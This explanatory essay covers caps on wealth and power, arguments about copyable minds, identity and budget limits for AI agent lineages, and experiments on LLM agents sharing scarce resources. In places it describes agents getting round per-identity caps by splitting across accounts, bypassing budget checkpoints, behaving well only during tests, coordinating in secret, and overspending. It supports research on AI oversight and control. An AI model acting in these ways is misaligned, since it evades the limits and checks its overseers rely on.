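The conditions also affect one another. Once peasants in West Bengal had a reason to report fields held in false names, their reports exposed hidden holdings and made false names less useful.

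### Hard cases

India's land ceilings met the condition about leaving, since land can't move, but in most states they met none of the other conditions. Detailed statutes did little to make up for this.

Sumptuary laws seem to meet all five conditions, at least for ordinary people in a small town. Their clothes were visible, and there was no point in having someone else wear the clothes for them. Officials had power over these people, some neighbours and employers gained from the rules, and moving away was expensive. But many of these laws spared the people at the top. The five conditions help explain whether enforcers can restrain somebody, but not whom they will choose to restrain. A cap on the most powerful people needs enforcers who don't depend on them, which is much harder to arrange than fining an ordinary person.

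A court can also fully enforce an order that applies to the wrong holder. After the breakup of Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller kept his share of each of the resulting companies.

Roman emperors don't fit the list, because they kept to one wife even though hardly anyone could have punished them for taking a second. The most likely explanation is that the rule restricted them little, since it limited only their marriages.

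Other limits that held may also have needed little enforcement. Most men could never have supported a second wife, and foragers could not have hoarded much meat even if nobody had stopped them.

Surviving institutions are also a biased sample, and Ostrom chose her cases because they had lasted. If 90 of 100 villages set clear boundaries and the boundaries had no effect on survival, about nine in ten of the surviving villages would still have them. Cox and colleagues reduced this problem by including failures, but only failures that someone had noticed and studied, and a village rule that people ignored from the start may have left no record.

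Court records can instead make a rule look less effective than it was, because they list the people who broke it and leave out those who obeyed. Castellón's 441 fines seem to show widespread cheating, but they were few compared with the estimated number of chances the farmers had to steal. Nobody can make even that rough estimate for most of the caps in the table, so "how well it worked" is often a judgement about the cases historians happened to learn of. The weakest inference is that a cap would bind a holder who could use every extra unit because another cap held when few people wanted to exceed it.

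## Arguments about copyable minds, 1994 to 2024

Unlike a forager with more meat than the camp can eat, a mind that can copy itself can always use more wealth to help pay for another copy. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what might follow.

Hanson wrote about "uploads", which are computer models of particular human brains. Someone would scan a brain, model each small part and its connections, and run the model on a computer. They wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works. Nobody has done this with a human brain, but much of Hanson's argument applies to any worker that is software.

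### Copying until the wage meets the cost

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She will agree to be copied if the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. The copy can start with nothing, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

Suppose clients spend 100 million a year on contract law, however many lawyers share the work. With 1,000 lawyers, each earns 100,000. Running a copy of an uploaded lawyer costs 10,000 a year, including loan repayments, and she is content to break even. Copying therefore continues until 10,000 lawyers earn 10,000 each. By then, human lawyers who can't live on that have left, and nearly everyone in the profession is a copy of her.

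Another upload might have stopped copying when the wage reached 20,000, but the wage will keep falling if the less demanding one carries on. All the lawyers could agree to stop at 20,000, but Hanson assumes that too many uploads would be willing to copy themselves for such a pact to hold. Hardin's herders had the same problem with their pasture.

Clients in this example get ten times as many lawyers for the same money. Hanson expects total wealth to rise as wages fall, so people with shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. The added wealth wouldn't help people who own little besides their ability to work. He advises them to sell part of their future wages in advance and buy other assets.

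If politicians had to act, Hanson wanted them to tax copies and compensate the losers. He thought that without a world government, a ban would only delay uploads until another country developed them. He conceded that, if each copy was counted separately, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

He doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. A lineage that made copies just for company would grow quickly and then run short of money. Competition would favour lineages that invested in whatever brought the best long-term return, whether that was more copies, new skills or rest.

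Hanson expanded these ideas in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which he expects most uploads to descend from fewer than a thousand people. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), accepted the technology for the sake of argument but complained that Hanson's reasoning from it wasn't rigorous.

The claim about wages is the strongest part, since it follows from supply and demand if copying is cheap and many sellers compete. With AI agents, the principal or the developer usually decides whether to run another copy, but competition should still push the price of the work towards the running cost. A company that controlled the only good model could keep the price higher by limiting copies.

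### Why property might survive

Hanson thought a world of many poor copies and a few rich owners was unlikely to end in revolt if uploads lived and traded among everyone else. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they know the killing might spread to blond people and then to anyone, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he warned against banishing uploads to space or treating them as property.

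Uploads would also want legal protection from one another. A thief who stole one copy of the lawyer could make millions more and force them to work as slaves.

Hanson thought that existing institutions could adapt to copies. Lenders could refuse any upload whose relative had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once. Courts could treat the family as one holder, at least for punishment, by holding all the copies responsible for a crime by any of them and imposing a fine, which the family could insure against. He called this workable but perhaps not ideal.

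### Bostrom's case for coordination at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), largely accepted Hanson's economics but worried more about where it would lead. He asked whether minds that spend part of their resources on friendship, art and play would survive long competition with minds that spend everything on growth. In the bleakest version, successful minds hand over so many mental tasks to specialised modules that nobody conscious is left to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom claimed only that people have no good reason to feel confident that this won't happen.

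Suppose two countries start equally rich. One spends part of its income on art and leisure and grows by 8% a year, while the other invests everything and grows by 10%. After a century the first country is about 2,200 times richer than it was, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 14%.

One response is to prevent minds devoted to growth from arising. Bostrom thinks this would fail because some people alive today would already be willing to copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. A government could instead tax the behaviour it dislikes and subsidise the kind of life it values. But a country that did this would grow more slowly than its rivals, and competition between countries would undo what the tax had achieved at home. The country's rulers might foresee this and drop the tax early.

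Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the process. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a very powerful machine. A moral code could also qualify if people everywhere followed it and favoured others who did.

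The argument depends on the first country losing something important, even though it ends up 2,200 times richer. Bostrom gives two reasons to think it does. The resources that went to its rival could have supported many more worthwhile lives. The rival might also eventually take what the first country owns, by force or by getting the law changed.

Hanson was less worried about a shrinking share, and told readers who didn't want to be copied to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom is less confident that property law would protect people who own a great deal but produce less than their competitors. The history of land reform partly supports both views. Owners kept most of their land in India, where they had political power, but lost it in occupied Japan.

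### Copies that act as one body

Hanson's comparison with short people works because short people disagree about most things and have tall friends. A million copies of one lawyer, however, might have far more in common with one another than with anyone else. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that such copies could form a "superorganism", a group whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

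The group would save a copy of a loyal worker while the worker was rested and alert. For each task, it would start a fresh copy from that saved state and delete the copy afterwards, before its aims could drift. It could also try different training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let this lineage outbid the others.

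The plan needs minds that accept being deleted. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere. Opinions about a thought experiment are weak evidence of how people would behave, but a few willing people would be enough to start such a lineage. AI agents seem to need much less persuasion. Users routinely end a session with a model and start another from the same weights.

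A lineage with shared aims could also limit its own numbers without courts. If the lawyer's family stopped at 5,000 copies and had the market to itself, it would take in 100 million a year and spend 50 million on running costs. At 10,000 copies it would have nothing left over. A copy that cared only about itself would still gain by making one more, but not one that cared about the family's total. The family would limit itself for the same reason a cartel does, to keep prices high.

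A family of copies that want the same thing would be much harder for outsiders to restrain, because its members would lack the conflicts of interest that lead people to report one another. Human enforcers have often relied on those conflicts, as when a first wife complains about a second, a cartel member confesses to avoid a fine, or an heir sues a sibling.

Threats also work less well against superorganisms. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its inhabitants in the retaliation. Ordinary people would see this as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could use captured resources to replace the lost copies, so it might attack anyway. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties may have to target what such a group wants to achieve, or the people who created it. They add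 that a group spread across several countries could survive action by any one country.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that sharing values has greater drawbacks than Shulman supposed. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. Replacing them all with copies of one standard worker would keep their aims aligned but could make the lineage slower to innovate. Hanson added that teams and firms share values much better than nations do.

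He thought property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the same gains. An upload could agree to the terms of its life before its creation, including that its life would end when the money ran out. The copies would need property law anyway to protect them from other lineages, and applying the same law within a family would take little extra effort.

Hanson's evidence comes from organisations whose members were never identical, so it applies less to copies that return to the same saved state every day. His point about learning is stronger. Copies that do short, standard tasks could easily keep the same aims, but copies that spend years on different work would probably develop different ones.

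Even exact copies of an agent can be rivals, depending on their goals. Two copies may compete if each wants money for itself, but if both want a particular company to prosper, they share the same goal. Bostrom and Shulman call the second kind of goal "non-indexical", meaning that it doesn't depend on who holds it. Many AI agents have such goals because they work for a principal.

### Votes and welfare payments

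Copying minds can also multiply the claims that a society grants to each person. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would happen if some software minds deserved the same moral concern as people. They argue that copying could then quickly make a universal basic income unaffordable.

Suppose a country of 100,000 people divides 1 billion a year equally among everyone who lives there. After it admits 1,000 digital minds, everyone gets about 9,900 a year. If the number of digital minds doubles every month, there will be about 4.1 million after a year, and the annual payment will fall to about 240. A digital mind might live comfortably on that when a human could not. Paying according to need wouldn't protect the humans, because the money that supports a human for a day could support a digital mind for a year.

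The digital minds would also have about 98% of the votes, which they could use to change the payments or the property laws. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any limit by asking whether people would accept it for themselves. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they would probably restrict its use. The two philosophers suggest three kinds of limit:

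- Anyone who creates a new mind first deposits enough money to support it.
- The state allocates a fixed number of permits to reproduce.
- Someone who makes copies shares their own vote with them.

At 5% interest, a deposit of 20,000 would support a mind that costs 1,000 a year to run. This would protect the welfare system but wouldn't limit the total number of copies, since a rich person could make a thousand deposits. Permits would limit the total as long as the state could find unlicensed copies. Three Japanese villages had a similar rule for their commons, which required a household to get permission before splitting in two.

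Making a person and their copies share one vote removes the political gain from copying. A person who made 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. But the state would need to know which minds came from which. The rule also becomes harder to defend as copies grow apart. A copy that had lived independently for fifty years could disagree with the original about everything and still have only a thousandth of a vote.

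Bostrom and Shulman also consider giving less political power to copies that someone has made illegally. That would discourage people from making them, but it would penalize the copies for an offence they didn't commit.

All these limits restrict freedoms that many people think everyone should have. Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the worry that special privileges for humans could resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They favour a compromise in which digital minds get, for example, 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, even this share could give humans most of what they want.

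That division would be difficult to maintain once humans were hugely outnumbered. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. The minds' identical aims would then help protect a limit, but humans would have to get those aims right from the start and decide whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent to the arrangement.

### Does competition favour selfish agents?

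Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, raised a similar worry without assuming that anyone would copy a human brain. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions. They don't have to copy themselves, since companies can copy whichever designs work best.

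One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another might tell its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better. If agents of the second kind start as 1% of all agents and spread 10% faster in each generation, they will make up about half after 48 generations. That would take about 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years, but four years if developers released a new generation every month.

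Hendrycks doubts that punishment would remove the trait. He cites Boehm's observation that human groups have punished bullies for thousands of generations without eliminating the tendency, because would-be bullies often restrain themselves when they might be caught. An AI agent could likewise behave well during tests. Hendrycks nevertheless thinks that coalitions like those Boehm described are among the more promising remedies, with cooperative agents uniting against selfish ones.

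Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that such strong conclusions needed a formal model. The example above has the same weakness, because it simply assumes a 10% advantage. Lawbreaking agents will spread more slowly than law-abiding ones if customers avoid them or if their principals pay large enough fines.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. Developers, like breeders, can select for obedience. They also plan their changes, borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes replace a whole design, so the usual model of natural selection fits AI development poorly. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

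This is a good reply to the fear that agents will inevitably turn against their owners. It is less reassuring about caps, because people also breed dogs to fight. A company might want an agent that obeys it and helps it evade every limit others try to impose.

### Many enforcers or one

If many rival lineages could police one another, nobody would need a singleton. Hanson relies on ordinary property law for this, while Shulman describes how two rivals who distrust each other could enforce a treaty. Each contributes copies to a joint inspection team, which works inside software that both sides can examine. The team can enter either side's territory, and any member can warn the outside world of a breach. Its messages must be short and public so that nobody can hide military secrets in them, and the inspectors regularly return to an earlier saved state, which erases what they have seen.

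This would solve a problem that human inspectors can't avoid, because they remember what they learn. It would also give each side a reason to watch the other, as tenants and landlords did on Japan's village land committees. But as Shulman recognises, a large enough network of such teams would itself be a singleton.

Bostrom acknowledges the danger of a singleton. If one country adopts a ruinous system, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. People under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, and surveillance might let it last for ever. Even so, he thought in 2005 that a singleton would probably form eventually. Hanson saw little reason to expect coordination on that scale, and accused Shulman's colleagues of an "obsession with making a god to rule us all".

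In their later work, Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise any AI police or army, so that no one can use it to seize power. They also discuss "treaty bots", AIs that enforce an agreement between rivals. If both sides build the bot together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw in it. The less skilled side could instead build the bot and let the other inspect it, but if it can't build one that is capable enough, it has to trust a bot that its rival understands better.

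## Making an agent's copies share one limit

Shulman and Bostrom suggested that copies of a mind could share one vote, but somebody would have to know which minds are copies of one another. A limit on what AI agents may spend or own has the same requirement. Computer scientists faced a simpler form of the problem around 2000, in networks where strangers' computers stored files for one another and anyone could join under any number of names.

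### Why a limit on each identity fails

These networks kept each file on several computers, so that one faulty or hostile computer could do little harm. This precaution fails if one person secretly runs all the computers. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a network without a central authority cannot in general prevent this.

In Douceur's setting, participants know one another only through messages, so a newcomer can show that it is separate from the others only by doing something that one party couldn't do for many identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle. This test works only if all participants have nearly equal resources and take it at the same moment, and Douceur considered both conditions unrealistic. If the puzzle is easy enough for a laptop, someone with the power of a thousand laptops can pass a thousand times. If participants can take the test at different times,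 one machine can pass under one name on Monday and another on Tuesday. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much, since sham members can vouch for one another.

AI agents meet neither condition. Some principals have vastly more compute than others, and an account doesn't need an agent behind it all the time, so one running agent can operate a thousand accounts in turn. Because accounts are so easy to create, an agent can get around a cap on each account by splitting what it accumulates among many of them.

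Douceur's result does not rule out using a central authority, such as a government, a bank or a platform. An authority can check that each identity belongs to a different person, charge for each identity, or track which agents descend from which.

### One credential per person

*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) mentions an old proposal called a pseudonym party. People meet in person at a set time, and each leaves with one token. This meets Douceur's timing condition, because nobody can be in two rooms at once.

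Newer proposals rely on an issuer that checks a passport or a fingerprint. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described "personhood credentials". An issuer gives each person at most one credential, which they can use without telling a website who they are. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records to track someone.

A person could link all their agents to such a credential. A trading platform would then add up the purchases of every agent linked to it, so a thousand copies would share one person's allowance.

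However, the privacy protection makes it difficult to enforce a limit across platforms. If the limit is 100 units and a person uses fifty platforms, their agents can gather 5,000 units while each platform records no more than 100. Cryptography might let people prove that their total is within the limit without revealing how much they hold on each platform, but every platform would have to participate.

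People can also lend or sell their credentials. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises to confirm that they are human and haven't registered before. In 2023, journalists reported a black market in its credentials. Buyers can use a stranger's credential to get around a limit, much as owners in benami holding use a servant's name. But they need another willing person for every extra allowance, and any of those people could report the scheme.

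A rule based on people also needs a way to count agents that work for a company or for nobody. The proposed A-corp is partly meant to provide one.

### Charging for each identity

An authority can instead make identities expensive, for example by requiring a phone number or a certified device for each. Maleki and colleagues show that this often costs a splitter much less than the designer intended, because one phone number may support several accounts. They call spreading the cost this way identity amortization.

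Let *K* be the price of the resource, *m* the number of identities it can support, and *c* whatever each identity costs separately. If *g* identities each have their own resource, they cost

*g*(*K* + *c*).

If they share, they cost

*K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose a marketplace requires a certified device for each agent. A device costs 100 units and registration costs 1. The designer expects each extra identity to cost 101, so splitting to gain another allowance worth 50 would lose money. But if one device can certify fifty agents, 1,000 agents need only twenty devices. Devices and registration then cost 3,000 units in total, or 3 per agent, which makes splitting very profitable.

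Raising the price of the device would mostly hurt honest users, because someone with one agent pays the whole increase while the splitter spreads it over fifty agents. A higher registration fee would add the same amount for every identity. The marketplace could also limit how many agents share a device.

Maleki and colleagues work out how strict such a limit must be, using 2013 and 2014 prices for passing Google's phone checks. A one-time verification code cost 14 cents and worked for one account. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents, and they assume it could support five accounts. At 42 cents, a SIM card cost as much as three codes, so it saved money only from the fourth account on. Limiting each number to three accounts would have removed that saving without raising the price for anyone who wanted one account, though it might have inconvenienced a large family sharing a phone.

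Without that limit, sixty accounts cost $8.74 with separate codes, $5.38 with shared SIM cards, or $2.02 with the cheapest SIM cards on sale. Real sellers seem to have found similar savings, because their cheapest verified accounts sold for 8.5 cents each, when an account with its own code should have cost them about 14.6 cents.

The same arithmetic applies to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays. In 2023 Tor raised the number of relays it accepts from one internet address from two to eight. At the network's size before the change, an attacker needed 938 relays to control a quarter of the directories that help people find hidden sites. Running that many relays took 469 addresses under the old limit and 118 under the new one. If an address costs five times as much as running a relay, the change made the attack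 about 54% cheaper. Maleki and colleagues don't know the actual price ratio, and the saving ranges from 8% to 72% across the ratios they considered. They don't claim that anyone exploited the change.

Limits can also depend on reputation, which is harder to share than a phone number. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out rules for a knowledge collection that AI agents maintain together. A new agent has the smallest possible voting weight and can't review others' work until it has built up a record. This stops someone from creating a thousand influential agents overnight, but a thousand copies could still all build good records over time. The paper leaves a full analysis of Sybil attacks, in which one party controls many identities, to later work.

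### A limit that follows the lineage

The authority could also let agents multiply freely but give each lineage one shared allowance. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) works out in detail how to do this.

In their example, an agent may spend up to 100 units. It rewrites its own code and produces two new versions. An inspector finds nothing wrong with either version and gives each the same permission as its parent, so together they can spend 200 units. If every version splits in two this way, the versions produced in the tenth round can together spend 102,400 units, even though every inspection was correct.

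Copies can also combine permissions. One copy might keep the right to read customers' records while another keeps the right to send messages outside the company. Together they could leak records that neither could leak alone.

Zhu and Wang keep the accounts in a ledger out of the agents' reach. The ledger records each version of an agent, along with its parent and its allowance, and a checkpoint checks the ledger before allowing any protected action. When an agent forks, the ledger retires the parent and activates the children in one step. The children's allowances can't total more than the parent had left.

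Suppose the parent has spent 25 units when it forks, and the children receive 45 and 30. The first child spends 20 and forks as well, so its own children divide the remaining 25. If *S* is what the lineage has spent so far, *b*ᵢ is what active member *i* may still spend, and *B* is the original grant, then at every point

*S* + Σ*b*ᵢ ≤ *B*.

Here the lineage has spent 45 units and its three active members may spend another 55, for a total of 100. Under this rule, Licinius Stolo's son would have received part of his father's 500 iugera instead of 500 of his own.

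The ledger activates the children and retires the parent in a single step because a crash between two separate steps would leave all of them able to spend. An agent might also restore a saved version of itself from before it had spent anything. The ledger treats the restored version as a new descendant, which can receive only what the lineage has left. Somebody outside the agent's control has to approve each new version.

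A penalty can also reach every copy. Each version's record lists all its ancestors, and if the authority cancels one of them, the checkpoint refuses every version descended from it. A copy that was offline at the time is refused when it next tries to act. This would remove one obstacle to deterring agents, which is that punishing one copy does little harm to the others.

Zhu and Wang prove that a lineage can't exceed its original grant however often it forks, and that restoring an old version never restores spent money. The proof depends on ten assumptions. The most demanding is that every protected action must pass through the checkpoint. If an agent has a bank password that works without the checkpoint, the guarantee doesn't cover what the agent does with the account. The ledger must also record every descendant and survive crashes without losing data. The checkpoint must classify each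 action correctly, so that an agent can't get a payment through by describing it as something else.

A prototype judged all 32 prepared test cases correctly, allowing 14 and refusing 18. A simpler rule that checks each new version separately got 29 right, but one of its three mistakes was to let two copies each have the full allowance. Most of the cases involve changes to a single agent, so the scores are weak evidence of how the two rules compare when agents fork often.

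Zhu and Wang also interrupted the prototype at 16 points during a handover. Each time it restarted with either the old version or the new one in charge, never both. They connected it to two public systems for self-modifying agents, but tried only one new version from each. The prototype doesn't check who is sending it commands, which a real one would have to do. The tests are good evidence that the program follows the design, but nobody has yet tried to defeat it with real money at stake.

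### Overspending by accident

A shared budget can also fail when nobody is trying to cheat. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents spent more than their users intended. The cases come from public bug reports about 21 software projects. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days.

Khan's wider collection of 110 reports also includes reports of missing safeguards and requests for spending limits. The largest group, 27 reports, involved agents that kept retrying a failed action. Another 11 involved an agent handing work to several others, which is the closest of the groups to copying. Khan searched for words such as "budget" and "runaway", so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

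When agents share a budget, problems often come from timing. Suppose 10 units are left and two agents check the balance before either spends anything. Both see 10, both spend 10, and the budget is 10 units short. When Khan reproduced this mistake, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. They never overspent with any of three proper safeguards in place.

One of these safeguards is a budget that a program can't copy. An agent that gives its budget to another agent no longer has it, and an agent that splits its budget gets two parts that add up to the original. Code that breaks these rules won't compile. An ordinary counter that handles one request at a time works just as well, but a programmer can forget to set it up properly.

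Many existing tools count spending only after each request, so they can let through a request that exceeds the limit. Khan's version sets money aside before each request. By default it sets aside four to six times what the request turns out to cost, which ties up money the agent could be using.

This works inside a single program, but when agents run on different companies' computers, messages can get lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user authorises two payments and a coordinator assigns one each to agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator waits, decides that A has failed, and gives A's permission to B, which makes another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, making three payments when the user authorised only two.

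Waiting longer before giving up doesn't solve this, because the coordinator can't tell a payment that failed from one that is merely late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the permission tied up until there is proof of what happened. The coordinator can release it only if the receiving service confirms that it made no payment and will refuse that request if it turns up later. At every moment, the budget has to balance:

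available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued.

When A's reply goes missing, one permission has been used, another may have been used, and none is available, so B can't pay again. If the receiving service never answers, the user may have to give up a permission that nobody used.

Zhu and Wang also prove that two groups of agents that can't communicate can't both be allowed to spend the last unit of a common pool. Each group needs its own share in advance, so one may run out while the other's share goes unused. A strict limit therefore makes a lineage less flexible, and some principals will prefer a looser limit. In tests with crashes, repeated messages and late replies, spending stayed within the budget.

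### Three ways to treat a copy

These systems limit what a lineage may spend but not what it may gather. Two copies of a trading agent might share a starting budget of 100 units and earn 10,000 each. Whether either has exceeded a cap on wealth depends on who owns the earnings.

Gurney and Morstatter (2026) show in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that the technology doesn't determine this. They simulated a market in which eight customers pay for route planning. Sixteen providers each had their planning skill copied once, and the providers and copies completed 64 tasks. Gurney and Morstatter ran the same market under three sets of rules.

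| What the copy becomes | Who owes the customer the work | Who gets paid | Participants in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | The supplier that takes the task | That supplier | 40 |
| Extra capacity under licence from the original provider | A temporary worker with no account | The original provider | 24 |
| A successor of the original provider | The whole lineage, until one member does the work | The member that does it | 40 |

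The copies planned the same routes in the same time under all three sets of rules, so an observer watching only the software couldn't have told which set applied.

How copies are classified affects the number of allowances under a cap on what each provider may own. If copies are new suppliers, there are 32 allowances instead of 16. If they are licensed capacity, there are still 16, because everything a copy earns belongs to the original provider. If they are successors, they share the lineage's duties but keep separate balances, so there would still be 32 holders under a cap unless it applied to each lineage's combined balance. Treating copies as licensed capacity therefore looks like the easiest way to keep a cap intact.

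The simulation doesn't show which rules would work best in practice. Every task succeeded, so the simulation never tested who bears the loss when a lineage fails to meet an obligation. The agents also had no opportunity to game the rules.

### Agents outside the ledger and lineages that cooperate

Whoever sets a shared limit also has to decide where a lineage begins. If it began with the model's weights, millions of unrelated customers of a popular model would share one limit, because all their sessions descend from the same weights. Zhu and Wang's lineages begin with a grant of authority, so two customers who use the same model have separate limits. But a customer who obtains two grants also has two limits. Someone still has to ration the grants, perhaps by allowing one per person, and then each person could run any number of copies under a single limit.

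Developers can also combine parts of two agents into one, which then has two parents with separate grants. Zhu and Wang's system does not register a successor with two parents. This avoids double counting but excludes combined agents, which developers may well want to make.

Some agents will never appear in the ledger. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the third, many of the useful controls are beyond the reach of any single organisation. Douceur found that Sybil attacks can't be stopped in a similar setting. Someone can run a model on their own computers and deal only with services that don't require registration.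 Banks, shops and suppliers of compute could refuse to serve unregistered agents, but this would restrain an agent only to the extent that it needs them.

Separate lineages can also cooperate. Suppose ten people each have an agent with a limit of 100 units, and the ten agents together buy up 1,000 units of something scarce. No agent has forked or exceeded its limit, and the ledger correctly shows ten independent owners. Zhu and Wang say that their method doesn't detect hidden coordination, so finding it would take the kind of investigation that competition authorities conduct into cartels. Agents that run on the same model may not need an agreement. Johnson notes that their judgments tend to be alike, so ten of them might buy the same thing at the same time without any coordination for investigators to find.

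## Experiments with rules among AI agents

Several experiments have tested whether AI agents that share something scarce can hold back together.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best known of these experiments, which is based on Hardin's problem of the shared pasture. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit.

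The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. If each agent takes 12 tons instead of 10, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. After a second month like this, 20 tons remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 tons needed for the same catch in the third.

Most of the fifteen models tested never kept a resource going for the full twelve months. The best, GPT-4o, managed it in 8 of 15 runs, and Claude 3 Opus in 7. Agents did better when they could talk to each other and when they were asked what would happen if everyone acted as they did. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. The others could restrain the newcomer only by talking to it, which in some runs persuaded it to catch less.

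### Newer models and powerful leaders

Those models are now old, and newer ones do better when all the agents are equal. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents share a pool of $120 that also doubled each round. Each could take up to $30 a round, although the pool could sustain only $15 each. In the main comparison, five of the six models, including GPT-5, kept the pool going for twelve rounds in every run. The game differs from GovSim in several ways, so the improvement isn't all due to the models.

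Borah then let one agent choose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In one version this agent, the "boss", still had a limit of $30. In another, a "king" could take everything that was left. GPT-5 groups survived all five runs under a boss and none under a king. The limit wasn't enough for some other models, though. GPT-4o-mini groups, which had always survived as equals, never survived under a boss.

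GPT-4o groups survived even under a king, though perhaps not because the king was considerate. In one run that Borah shows in detail, the king took little until the last round, then took a large share once there was no later harvest to protect.

### Agents that write their own limits

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents in a GovSim fishery could make laws, much as Ostrom's farmers did. The agents wrote each law as a short program, which could cap catches, redistribute savings or expel a member. A checker tested the law on a copy of the game, and the agents voted on it. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round.

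Each agent needed 7 tons of fish a round to survive. When the lake had plenty of fish, lawmaking raised the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%. This result is encouraging but uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. Across all versions of the game, nearly half the proposed laws capped catches, and about a third of these caps passed.

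In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 tons a round to agents who needed 35. Only one of 40 lawmaking groups avoided starvation. The agents often proposed expelling someone, but they almost never approved it when the test run had shown who would be expelled. Agents voted for expulsion bills they had written 66% of the time when the test showed that others would be expelled, and 19% of the time when it showed that they themselves would be.

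Rehm then had agents vote on versions of one expulsion law, each on a separate ballot. They approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote, so they hadn't overlooked it. Agents might therefore accept a limit more readily before anyone has exceeded it.

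In the harsh version, survival without starvation rose to 27.5% when groups started with a shared reserve of 100 units, and to the same level when agents reasoned at greater length. The groups with a reserve mostly shared it out, while the successful groups of agents that reasoned longer all expelled members. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival only to 15%.

The game enforced these laws itself, so no agent had to catch or punish an offender. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish others for contributing too little to a common fund. They tended to punish the more generous contributors instead, and cooperation did not improve. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models became free riders in a similar game, where agents could choose each round whether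 to join a group with punishments. Elected leadership can help. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) found that groups did best when they elected a policy, and they usually elected agents who wanted the whole group to do well.

### A ban and an enforced rule

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one. In the experiment, two AI agents each run a firm, and both firms sell the same two products. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and prices fall as the firms make more. Economists call this a Cournot market. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival.

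The experiment follows an earlier one in which two firms each made the same two products. Each product cost one firm 40 a unit and the other firm 50, and each firm had the lower cost for one product. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total amount the two firms made of it. If each firm makes whatever is most profitable given the other's output, it produces about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price of each product is then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round.

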